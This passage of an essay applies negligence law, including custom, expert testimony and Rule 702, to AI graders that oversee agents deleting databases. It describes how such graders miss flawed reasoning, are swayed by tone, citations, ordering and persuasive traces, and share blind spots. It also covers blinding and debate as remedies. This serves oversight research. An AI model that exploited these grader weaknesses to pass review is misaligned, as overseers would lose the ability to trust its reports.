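The overseer locks the grade at the end of stage 2, and a different grader handles stage 3. The contents of the unopened logs stay hidden until then because they don't affect whether the agent should have opened the logs, which is a question of breach in negligence law. They matter to the separate question of causation, which is whether opening the logs would have helped.

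A program should assemble the file from records saved before the deletion, using the same fields for every run. A person who knows about the tax return might write a summary that is accurate but gives a hint by mentioning invoices. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) shows how much such summaries can reveal. Four models diagnosed emergency patients correctly 25.4% of the time from information largely available on arrival. They were right 39.7% of the time from summaries based on notes that doctors wrote after the diagnosis, and 45.3% of the time from the histories in those notes. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not narrow the gap. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because the information from arrival did not include the doctor's first interview with the patient.

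The file should also leave out the reason for selecting the run. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI graders checked the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One grader had also received a false warning from an earlier screening. That grader deferred to the warning and failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99.

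If only failed runs go to review, the grader can infer that any run it sees has failed. To hide the outcome, the overseer could mix each incident with nine routine deletions. This takes ten times as much grading, but it also checks deletions that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. At the hypothetical rates used earlier, about four of the nine would also rest on a one-minute check.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, used a partly blinded review for medical AI. Their grader knew each patient's final diagnosis but not the evidence that arrived after the decision. Its prompt contained four rules against hindsight:

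- Judge each decision on the evidence available at the time.
- Accept defensible alternatives.
- Don't penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
- Don't call a decision harmful merely because it disagrees with the diagnosis.

The grader still rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' reference ratings. The physicians also knew the diagnosis, so knowing it can't by itself explain the gap. Chen and colleagues did not test a grader without the diagnosis, a comparison that would have shown how well the rules worked. The same rules would suit a database review, but withholding the outcome is safer than relying on them.

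Blinding has other drawbacks. The people restoring the data need all the facts immediately, so they can't also be the blinded graders. If the log has gaps, the outcome may be evidence of what the agent did, as in the Bayes example, but a blinded grader can't use it. The overseer should allow a locked grade to change if stage 3 reveals a mistake in the record, and should keep both grades with the reason for the change. A grader may also recognise a well-known incident from its training data and so know how it ended, even if the file omits it.

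A blinded grader, like the overseer in MONA, may make the same mistake as the agent and treat old databases as if nobody reads them. Only outcomes will reveal this mistake, so someone has to collect the losses found in stage 3 and use them to revise the required checks for later runs.

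## Custom as evidence of reasonable care

Custom, meaning what people in a trade or profession usually do, is the obvious source for the list of checks that a blinded grader requires before a deletion. A contractor who deletes a database without asking the owner looks careless if nine in ten engineers ask first. If only one in ten asks, the contractor has an excuse, but it may be a poor one because the other engineers may be careless too.

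American courts take their general rule from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Learned Hand decided fifteen years before he wrote his formula. In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and each tug lost its last barge.

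The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten every morning and night. That evening's forecast said the wind would become "fresh to strong", and the master of the Montrose admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had received a report like it. He received none because the only radio receivers aboard the tugs were the masters' own, and they were out of order. Only one coastal line supplied its tugs with receivers, so the tugs' owner could say that it had done what nearly every line did.

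Hand replied that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that common practice never defines it, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Some precautions are so necessary that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone else omits them too. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it warned of dangers that the crew of a slow tug towing half a mile of barges had no other way to discover. The court held the tugs liable, but they shared the loss with the barges, which had leaked and whose pumps had failed.

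The case didn't need so broad a rule. Hand also wrote that "there was no custom at all" about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not, and that when some people have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say they were right. The second point is too hasty as a general principle, because one cautious company may be wasting its money, and a court that always sided with the most careful firm would turn every extra precaution into a duty. Hand's conclusion is still sound because a receiver was cheap compared with the barges and coal it could save. He later put this comparison into his formula.

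### Why doctors were different

Peters (2024) writes in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that American doctors were subject to the ordinary rule at the start of the twentieth century. As their social standing rose, courts began to let them set their own legal standard, so that a doctor who followed customary practice was not negligent. Courts and scholars mainly argued that lay jurors could not sensibly condemn a treatment most doctors used, and that doctors, unlike merchants and railroads, could be trusted to put safety before income. In a 2017 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, judges reasoned that care need not be scientifically tested or proven effective if other physicians customarily provide it.

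An English court took a similar position in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the source of the test the Welsh council relied on in the windows case. John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression. His doctors gave him no drug to relax his muscles and did not strap him down, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors used relaxants, others avoided them because of a small risk of death, and some thought restraints made fractures more likely. The judge told the jury that a doctor could follow either responsible school of opinion, and the jury found for the hospital.

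*Bolam* doesn't require a majority, so it protects a respectable minority as well as common practice. But it also seems to let any few experts clear a colleague by testifying that they would have done the same, a problem the House of Lords addressed in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital had serious trouble breathing. A nurse called a doctor, who did not come, and the boy's heart stopped, causing severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that a doctor should have come, but the doctor said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had. Her absence therefore made no difference unless not putting in a tube would also have been negligent.

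The experts disagreed about the tube. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a court need not accept a body of expert opinion unless it can withstand logical analysis, and in particular unless the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject professional opinion on this ground only rarely. He did not reject it here, since inserting the tube had its own risks and the boy had seemed to recover quickly from two earlier episodes, and the claim failed.

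### The pressure test in *Helling v. Carey*

The Supreme Court of Washington went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling's eye doctors treated her for years without measuring the pressure inside her eyes. By the time they discovered that she had glaucoma, a disease in which that pressure damages the optic nerve, she was 32 and had lost most of her sight. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court agreed that the doctors had followed the custom but still found them negligent. It quoted Hand's opinion about the tugs and described the test as simple, inexpensive and harmless.

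Suppose the test cost $5. At a rate of one case in 25,000 patients, doctors would spend $125,000 on tests for each case they found, so testing was worthwhile if saving a young person's sight was worth more than that. But if the test also wrongly flagged 5% of healthy patients, and each of them then needed $200 of further examinations, that would add about $10 per patient and raise the cost of finding one case to about $375,000. These prices are made up, and even the higher amount might be worth spending. But the judges did not make the second calculation, and they wrote as if the test would show conclusively whether each patient had the disease.

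Their defenders can fairly say that nobody had shown that the profession had made the calculation either. A cutoff at age 40 might reflect careful study, or it might be a round number that doctors learned in training. But a court sees only the patient who went blind, not the 24,999 others who would have taken the test without benefit. This makes courts poorly placed to set screening policy, and hindsight makes the problem worse. Washington's legislature tried to undo the decision a year later, but the state's supreme court held in 1979 that the new statute had not done so. Few courts elsewhere followed the original decision.

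### What the 2024 restatement changed

In May 2024, the American Law Institute approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. The Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers whose summaries of the law influence courts. Under section 5, a doctor has taken reasonable care if similar providers would consider the care competent in a similar situation. An expert witness therefore has to say what other doctors consider competent, which may be more than most of them do. If hospitals are so short of staff that most doctors skip a check they all think they should do, a standard based on custom would excuse the omission, but section 5 might not.

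Peters, who advised the drafters, considers this less radical than it sounds. By 2000, about 40% of states already used the language of reasonable care, and judges in many of the others let experts testify that a doctor's care was unacceptable without showing that it was unusual. Experts often could not have shown this, because they rarely know what proportion of doctors would have acted as the defendant did.

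The drafters still argued for some time about how much weight custom should have. In an early version, custom at least presumptively set the standard. Plaintiffs' lawyers objected strongly, and the drafters removed the presumption. Under the compromise reached in January 2024, prevailing practice is usually competent, but what other professionals regard as competent is ultimately decisive. In the comments, the drafters also call *Helling* anomalous. Helling herself would probably lose under section 5, because eye doctors at the time did not consider it incompetent to leave young patients untested.

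The new standard gives jurors more room to disagree with common practice, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they will misuse it. In studies that Peters reviews, patients won only about half of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers thought they should win, and 10% to 20% of the weak cases, which the reviewers thought they should lose. Doctors who review weak cases disagree with one another more often, in 25% to 30% of them.

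Under Section 6, as Healthcare Perspectives Blog explains, a doctor who followed an authoritative practice guideline can use it to support a finding of reasonable care, but a patient can't use a doctor's departure from one to establish a breach. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026), by one of the restatement's three drafters, defends this arrangement against critics. The restatement is not binding, and *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), published in a leading medical journal, expected many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for the time being.

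### When common practice is good evidence

A custom is worth following when it sums up what many people have learned separately. It does this only if those people decide for themselves, find out when they are wrong, and bear the consequences. Trades differ a good deal in how well they meet these conditions.

The evidence Hand relied on shows how hard it is to count independent opinions. Four other tows had gone into the Delaware Breakwater before the gale, and he valued their masters' decisions as the judgment of impartial experts who had acted on it at the time. But one master went in first, and Hand acknowledged that two of the three who followed had acted partly on that master's example. They had also heard the morning forecast, so they were not simply copying him. The four decisions were better evidence than one, but weaker than four independent decisions would have been.

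Peters's examples from medicine show what happens without feedback. Radical mastectomy is an operation that removes the breast and the muscle beneath it. Cancer doctors were so confident in it that they prevented clinical trials of it for decades. Thousands of women had the operation, which Peters calls worthless. Its popularity was no evidence in its favour, because nobody had compared it with anything. Even when evidence exists, it can spread slowly. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year.

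Financial incentives also distort custom. Doctors who own a laboratory or an X-ray facility order far more tests than doctors who don't, and cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them more often than those who don't. The tug owner was in a similar position, since it would have paid for the receivers while the coal's owners bore much of the loss.

Engineers who delete old databases pick up habits from the same tutorials and from each other. If somebody still needs the data, a year may pass before anyone notices it is gone, and the engineer may have left by then. The finance team suffers the loss. A survey showing that most engineers make only a one-minute check would therefore be weak evidence that such a check is enough. A custom of making backups before changing a live system is better evidence of reasonable care, because engineers who skip the backup usually discover any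 damage the same day and have to repair it themselves.

### How much weight people and language models give to custom

Jurors may treat common practice as one fact among others, and under Hand's rule they should. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) tested whether they do. In one experiment, 99 people acted as jurors in four accident cases. The cases differed in how many people take the precaution the defendant omitted (90% or 10%) and in whether that precaution was worth its cost. Each participant's verdict and confidence level together made a negligence score on a 21-point scale.

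Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek R1. Each model played 99 invented people, with details such as age, income, religion and politics, and judged every case in a fresh session so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. Arbel then ran everything again without the invented people, for 5,529 usable answers in all. The model figures in the table come from the version with invented people.

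| Change in the case | Effect on people's scores | Effect on models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 90% take the precaution, instead of 10% | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost, instead of not | +1.11 | +4.41 |

People's average score was 15.25 when 90% of people took the precaution and 10.27 when 10% did. The effect of cost was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.35 to 2.56, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect, and Jaeger's later, larger study did find one. The comparison between custom and cost also depends on how much each varied. The change in custom was huge, and a precaution that cost a thousandth of the expected loss might have moved people more. Jaeger adds that real jurors seldom get such clear information about custom or cost.

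All the models but Gemini 2.5 Pro, six of the seven, also gave more weight to common practice than to cost. But the models exaggerated both effects, roughly doubling the effect of common practice and quadrupling that of cost. Arbel suggests they may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or picked up a real human tendency that Jaeger's sample was too small to detect. Mistral Medium came closest to people overall, at 7.42 for common practice and 1.69 for cost. All of these models are now more than a year old.

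Arbel proposes that judges use models somewhat like a dictionary, to check their own sense of what ordinary people find reasonable, while remaining free to disagree. That seems defensible for the direction of an effect but not for its size. Separate sessions prevent a model from making its answers consistent, but the thousands of answers still come from only seven models, so they aren't as independent as answers from thousands of jurors would be.

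An AI grader that responds to common practice as strongly as in the first row of the table might excuse a one-minute check if the file mentions that most agents make one. The paired-copy test for outcome knowledge works here too, with one copy stating that 90% of agents read the access logs first and the other stating that 10% do. If the two grades differ much, the file should leave that information out.

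### When models agree

AI developers rely on custom, though they don't call it that. They first train a model to predict what people wrote, and may later train it to imitate solutions that people have demonstrated. Either way, the model learns what people usually do. This is a sensible place to start, but people skip tedious checks that an agent could do with almost no effort, and an agent that imitates them takes the same risk. Arbel notes that norms keep changing after a model's training data ends, so a model may also follow an outdated practice, much as the tug owners did.

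A second method is to have a model answer the same question many times and keep the most common answer. In the Qwen team's test, this beat three reward models that chose among eight answers. Voting reduces random errors by favoring the model's usual answer, but it does so whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model must choose whether to delete a particular database, and it chooses correctly 70% of the time. The majority of 11 attempts will then be correct about 92% of the time. But if the model chooses correctly only 40% of the time, the majority will be correct about 25% of the time.

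Asking several different models seems safer, but they have often learned from much of the same public text, and some have learned from text that other models wrote. Suppose five AI graders review deletions that should not go ahead, and each grader wrongly approves 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, all five will approve the same bad deletion in 0.2⁵ of cases, or about one in 3,000. Now suppose that in 15% of cases the graders share a blind spot, such as the belief that nobody reads a database without new records, and all approve. In the other cases they make mistakes independently. The chance that all n graders are wrong is

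s + (1 − s) × eⁿ

where s is the chance of a shared blind spot and e is each grader's error rate in the remaining cases. To keep each grader's total at 20%, e has to be about 5.9%. With five graders the formula gives 15%, almost 500 times the figure for independent graders. A hundred graders would still give 15%. The first grader's approval was wrong one time in five, and all the others together have barely improved on it.

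An overseer can't estimate s from agreement alone, because graders agree both when they are all right and when they make the same mistake. Estimating s requires cases in which somebody knows the right answer, such as deletions that later turned out to have destroyed needed data. Using a model from another developer as a grader may reduce s a little. Adding a grader with different information will usually reduce it more, and so will asking the owner of the database, who may remember the tax return.

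The graders' reasons can also be more useful than the number of graders who agree. Following *Bolitho*, the overseer would ask whether any of the five had considered that people can read old records without adding new ones, and had weighed that risk against the effort of checking. If all five approved because the database had no new records, their approvals rest on the same bad argument. If one grader objects that the access logs are still unread, the overseer should read them, even though the vote was four to one. Judging the reasons also protects good but unusual reasoning. Peters makes this point about doctors, who under a strict custom rule can be safer from liability using a discredited treatment than a well-supported new one.

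### Standards in a young industry

AI companies, governments and standards bodies are now writing standards for building and testing AI systems, and scholars disagree about how much a court should defer to these standards. They are not yet customs in the ordinary sense, because a custom is something people already do and a standard can be written before anyone follows it. Written standards and actual practice also differ in medicine, where nearly half of physicians do not follow clinical guidelines, according to studies that Peters cites.

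Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will let AI standards settle negligence cases, because compliance with earlier technical standards was almost never conclusive and a violation was rarely enough on its own. AI standards are also appearing before there is much experience of accidents, whereas technical standards have more often gained legal importance late in a technology's development, after accidents showed what was dangerous. Hurwitz and Lu still expect lawyers to use AI standards, for example to show that a precaution was feasible. Standards have a stronger role under the EU's AI Act, where a company that follows the officially adopted standards for high-risk systems is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover.

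Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would give the profession much more authority. She proposes licensing AI engineers, as states license doctors, and having them develop technical and ethical standards that they enforce on each other. Following customary care would help shield an engineer from a malpractice claim, and an engineer whose employer wanted less careful work could cite the standard and refuse. Bryan Choi, another law professor, is sceptical of a professional standard for AI engineers because the field is so new and has so little consensus. Sharma answers that these are reasons to create institutions that would force the field to mature.

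Her main example suggests that Choi's caution is wise in the short term. In 2020 developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing Covid-19 and predicting its course, one of them built, tested and in use within four weeks. A later review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, often because of basic errors in how their makers had trained or tested them. A court that had asked what most developers of these tools did would have found that poor practice was customary. Licensing might have prevented some of those errors, but only if the profession had first agreed on better methods than those in common use.

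As a compromise for negligence law in general, Solomon suggests that judges adopt presumptive rules that defer to custom, regulation and the market. He doubts that juries are especially good at identifying social norms. Such a presumption suits a trade with a long record of accidents and corrections, but in AI it would require an injured person to disprove what may be the industry's first guess. Shared habits in AI are fairly weak evidence of reasonable care, because a few large companies develop the most capable models, they watch each other closely, and outsiders can bear much of the harm when something goes wrong.

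A standard that a company adopted before an accident can still be useful evidence, because it shows what the company knew and thought feasible, and hindsight about that accident can't have shaped it. It is therefore better evidence against a company that ignored it than in favour of one that complied. The restatement's rule for medical guidelines is the reverse, giving more protection to doctors who complied. Doctors have a better claim to that protection where their guidelines rest on clinical trials. An AI developer could earn similar protection by publishing how often systems that passed its required checks went on to cause harm.

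## Expert testimony and AI graders

Jurors can't work out for themselves when a surgeon should have stopped an operation, so in a malpractice trial expert witnesses explain what competent practice required, and the jurors decide whether the defendant fell short of it. A patient without an expert normally loses before the trial begins, unless the mistake is obvious, such as a sponge left inside the body.

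The two sides' experts usually disagree, and the jurors must choose between them. They may accept all of an expert's opinion, part of it or none. But people who need an expert to explain a subject will struggle to judge which of two experts is right. Courts partly address this problem by examining an expert's method before the jury hears the opinion.

An AI grader often decides both which checks a careful agent would have made before deleting a database and whether the agent being graded made them. Usually nobody cross-examines the grader or calls a second expert, so an overseer has good reason to borrow the courts' tests for expert testimony.

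### Examining the expert's method

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted to call an expert who had tested his truthfulness by measuring his blood pressure. A federal appeals court ruled the evidence inadmissible because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Like custom, this test can admit a bad method that everyone uses and exclude a good one that is new. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use it.

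The Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children had serious birth defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea. No published study of people had found that the drug caused such defects, but the families' experts relied on animal studies and a new analysis of the existing data. The Court told trial judges to assess whether an expert's method is sound. They can consider whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether it is generally accepted.

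The Court also said that judges should examine the method and not the conclusion. It retreated from this four years later in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with huge doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is too great an "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. The mouse study could have been sound and still have been weak evidence about an adult electrician. An agent leaves a similar gap when it infers "nobody needs this" from "no new records".

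*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended these tests to experts who aren't scientists. A tire had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert believed that a failure like this came from a defect unless the tire showed at least two of four signs of misuse. The tire was bald in places and showed some of the signs, but he thought them too slight to count. He couldn't say whether it had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony because nothing showed that his way of inspecting tires by sight and touch could determine whether a defect had caused this blowout. It did not object to such inspections in general. Similarly, a grader that reliably finds mistakes in algebra may still be unreliable at judging deletions.

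Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now combines these requirements. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had left these requirements for jurors to weigh, when judges were supposed to decide first whether they were met. A 2023 amendment therefore put the more-likely-than-not standard into the rule's text.

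As a result, a court in a negligence trial can examine an expert's reasoning more closely than the defendant's. For example, an engineer who testifies about a driver's conduct has to justify each step of their reasoning, while the driver only has to have driven carefully.

### The side that hired the expert

An expert with a sound method can still favour the client. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. The gap was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which calls for judgments about traits such as remorse, than on an instrument based mostly on facts such as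 age and past convictions.

In real cases, lawyers can also look for experts who already agree with them, so the two sides' experts may differ more than they did in the experiment. The bias would be hard to catch by testing only the experts' methods, because everyone in the experiment used the same well-researched instruments.

An overseer can use the paired-copy test to check an AI grader for the same bias. In one copy, the client is the company that built the agent, and in the other it is the customer that lost the data. If the scores differ, the prompt should leave out who wants the review.

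One of the courts' two main remedies is to appoint a neutral expert. Federal judges can do this, but only about one in five had ever done so when Cecil and Willging surveyed them for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993. Neutrality is also hard to define when a profession is divided. In *Bolam*, a court-appointed psychiatrist would have belonged to one of the schools that disagreed about muscle relaxants.

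The other remedy, which Australian courts use widely, is to question the experts together. They meet beforehand and write down where they agree and disagree, then give evidence side by side and respond to each other. This quickly shows what the dispute is about. However, a confident expert can dominate a better one, and the procedure doesn't address a mistake they share. Two AI graders could similarly list their disagreements before either gives a score, and a person would then need to read only those points.

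### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on an AI system. It doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran a facial recognition program but doesn't know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to such output.

The rule is not in force. The judiciary published a draft for comment in August 2025, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported two hearings and more than 70 written comments. According to Furman, some commenters saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The law firm Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice called the draft too broad.

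In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to publish the new version for comment, so that it could consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from LCJ, which represents corporate defendants. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project.

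The revised draft is still useful for deciding what to ask about an AI grader. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. The questions in the accompanying note are whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have access to it.

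The note advises courts to exclude a result in most cases when nobody can explain how the system reached it. But an expert could overcome the objection by describing how developers trained the system and showing that it rarely errs. An AI grader's error rate also seems to be better evidence than its explanations. A grader can write a fluent explanation for every score, and that explanation may be no more faithful than the trace the grader is scoring.

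### Whether models share people's sense of what is reasonable

A grader that replaces jurors also has to judge what is reasonable roughly as people do. Patel and colleagues compared AI models with people on 25 quantities of some legal importance, including Tobia's thirteen. They asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 each question 20 times. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and half the ideal one.

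On 23 of the 25 questions, the models' answers differed significantly from people's idea of the reasonable amount, but most of the differences were moderate. One way to measure them is

P = P(M > H) + ½ × P(M = H)

where M is a randomly chosen answer from a model and H is one from a person. If neither tends to be higher, P is 0.5. It was between 0.2 and 0.8 on 21 questions.

The models usually agreed with one another much more than people did. Nearly all of them said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home. Most models answered exactly $50 when asked what a city could charge for a demonstration permit, while half of the people gave answers at least $75 away from their own group's median.

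Patel and colleagues also noticed that the models tended to favour companies and the government:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a carmaker's profits to spend on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Time an employer can stop a former employee from joining a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
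| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

They write that no median was wildly different from people's, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. However, 90 days is the removal period in American immigration law, and 24 hours is the notice that many states require of landlords. The models may have reproduced a legal rule where people relied on their sense of fairness. That would explain some of the agreement between models and some of the tilt, but not the answer about car safety. The questions were not designed to detect favouritism, and the models had to answer without reasoning.

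The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men and of white, older and more educated people. The largest of these differences, for education, was a quarter of a standard deviation.

If the tilt carries over to grading, a company that asks an AI grader how much checking its agent owes to outsiders could get a lenient answer. The narrow spread also matters, because disagreement among jurors shows that a case is close, while 26 models can all give the same answer to a question that divides people.

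### Nonsense with the right answer

An expert reviewing a colleague's work should notice bad reasoning even when the conclusion is right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven AI graders on 500 pairs of solutions to mathematics and science problems. Both solutions in each pair reached the right answer, but one explained it better. The creators of the test set had GPT-4-Turbo ruin the reasoning in the better solution while keeping its answer. A good grader should then prefer the other solution.

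The flaws were obvious. In one problem, a book costs $4, a magazine half as much, and a pen $1 less than the magazine. The ruined solution reaches the correct price of $1 for the pen using "quantum shopping", the riddle of the Sphinx and the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale.

Lukassen and colleagues also made changes that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the solutions. A grader sometimes changes its mind for no reason, so they measured the effect of a change as

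E = CR − RR

CR is the share of verdicts that a grader repeats when it gets the same prompt again, and RR is the share it keeps after the change. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated almost 100% of its verdicts but kept only 71% when one solution had an emotional tone, so the tone changed about 29 verdicts in 100. The next table gives the number of verdicts changed per 100 for three irrelevant changes and, for ruined reasoning, the number of flaws per 100 that the grader overlooked, with a similar correction for chance.

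| Grader | Ruined reasoning overlooked | Emotional tone | Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 17 | 15 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 38 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 29 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 35 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 35 | 3 | 6 |

The 2026 models are much less sensitive to order than the two from 2024, but they overlooked slightly more ruined solutions than GPT-4o did. Missing between 2 and 10 in 100 is a poor result for arguments this absurd, especially as the grader could compare each one with a sound solution. An overseer usually has a single trace whose flaw looks plausible, and so could miss a much larger share. The Qwen team's tests are closer to that situation, and in them some reward models accepted nearly every faulty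 step behind a right answer.

Tone had a far larger effect. When the better solution sounded cheerful, sad, angry or frightened, the typical 2026 grader's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Some of this drop may be justified, because an emotional rewrite can also make a solution less clear. The graders also penalized citations. In a separate set of answers to user questions, adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered typical accuracy from 67% to 31%, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89%. A test that puts citations only on bad answers would therefore make a grader that penalizes citations look more accurate than it is.

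Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each verdict and write no explanation. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 graders but are more easily swayed by order and by claims about what most people prefer. Perplexity Decider and Clef changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts after such a claim, compared with 6% for Qwen3.8-27B, the model both are built on. A person could review the verdicts with low probabilities, since in most of the tests about 30% of those below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But emotional tone and citations on the better answer changed even confident verdicts.

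### Advocates, debates and critics

In court, each side's lawyer has a strong motive to point out the other side's bad arguments, so courts don't rely on jurors to spot them all. AI researchers have tried to get the same benefit from debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Weaker models that judged the debates chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

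Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tried debate on more kinds of task, including mathematics and code. Debate consistently worked better than having a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer. But compared with letting the judging model answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had information the judging model lacked, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Both experiments used models that are now old, but the pattern makes sense, since expert testimony is also most useful when the expert knows something the jurors don't.

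A simpler alternative is a critic, a model that looks for mistakes in another model's work without defending an answer of its own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to review code, and it found more bugs than contractors paid to do the same. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

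An agent's trace is one-sided advocacy because it explains why the deletion seemed fine. A critic told to make the best case against the deletion could point out that the agent never opened the access logs. But the critic would also object to a careful deletion, much as an expert working for one side tends to favor that side. The overseer therefore needs to know how often the critic's objections are wrong.

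Another danger of adversarial testimony is that the better advocate wins regardless of the facts. Suttle and Lillis (2026) study this in legal decisions in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They note that a good judge is willing to change their mind but doesn't always agree with the most convincing lawyer.

Their experiment uses 15 appeals that divided the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some models write arguments for each side, and others decide the case after reading the facts and a selection of those arguments. The law and the facts stay the same, so changes in the verdict with the choice of advocates show how much the advocacy matters. In an invented example, a model sides with a tenant in 70% of trials when the stronger advocate writes for the tenant and in 40% when the stronger advocate writes for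 the landlord, so the quality of the advocates accounts for 30 percentage points.

Suttle and Lillis report that how persuadable models appear depends on whether one advocate or two argue the case. An overseer therefore can't assume that a grader that resists a single persuasive trace will also do well in a debate. Suttle and Lillis chose divided cases, which have no agreed right answer that would separate good persuasion from bad. An overseer could add cases with a known answer, in which the stronger advocate sometimes argues for the wrong side. A good grader would change its verdict when given a relevant fact, but not when given the same facts in better prose.

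### Qualifying a grader

A trial judge decides whether an expert is fit to answer a particular question before the jury hears the answer. An overseer can do the same for a grader before relying on its scores, using the requirements of Rule 702:

| Requirement for an expert | Equivalent for an AI grader |
|---|---|
| The testimony will help the jury | The grader finds flaws that an automatic check of the log or result would miss |
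| It rests on sufficient facts or data | The file contains the trace, the command log and the rules in force that day, but not the outcome |
| It comes from reliable methods | The overseer has measured the grader's error rates on this kind of task |
| It applies those methods reliably to the case | Each grade cites the step and log entry it relies on, and people recheck a sample |

Measuring the error rates takes the most work. For database deletions, the overseer could collect 200 records that experienced engineers consider sound. In half of them, an engineer would change the evidence or one inference so that the reasoning no longer supports the deletion, but leave the deletion and its good result unchanged. For example, the agent in the original record might have checked two years of access logs. In the altered record, the logs cover six months, but the agent still writes that nobody has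 used the data for two years. Engineers should write these flaws themselves, since a model might introduce only the kinds that models can detect.

Suppose the grader catches 88 of the 100 planted flaws and wrongly objects to five of the 100 sound records. If one in ten real deletions rests on flawed reasoning, the grader would sort 1,000 deletions as follows.

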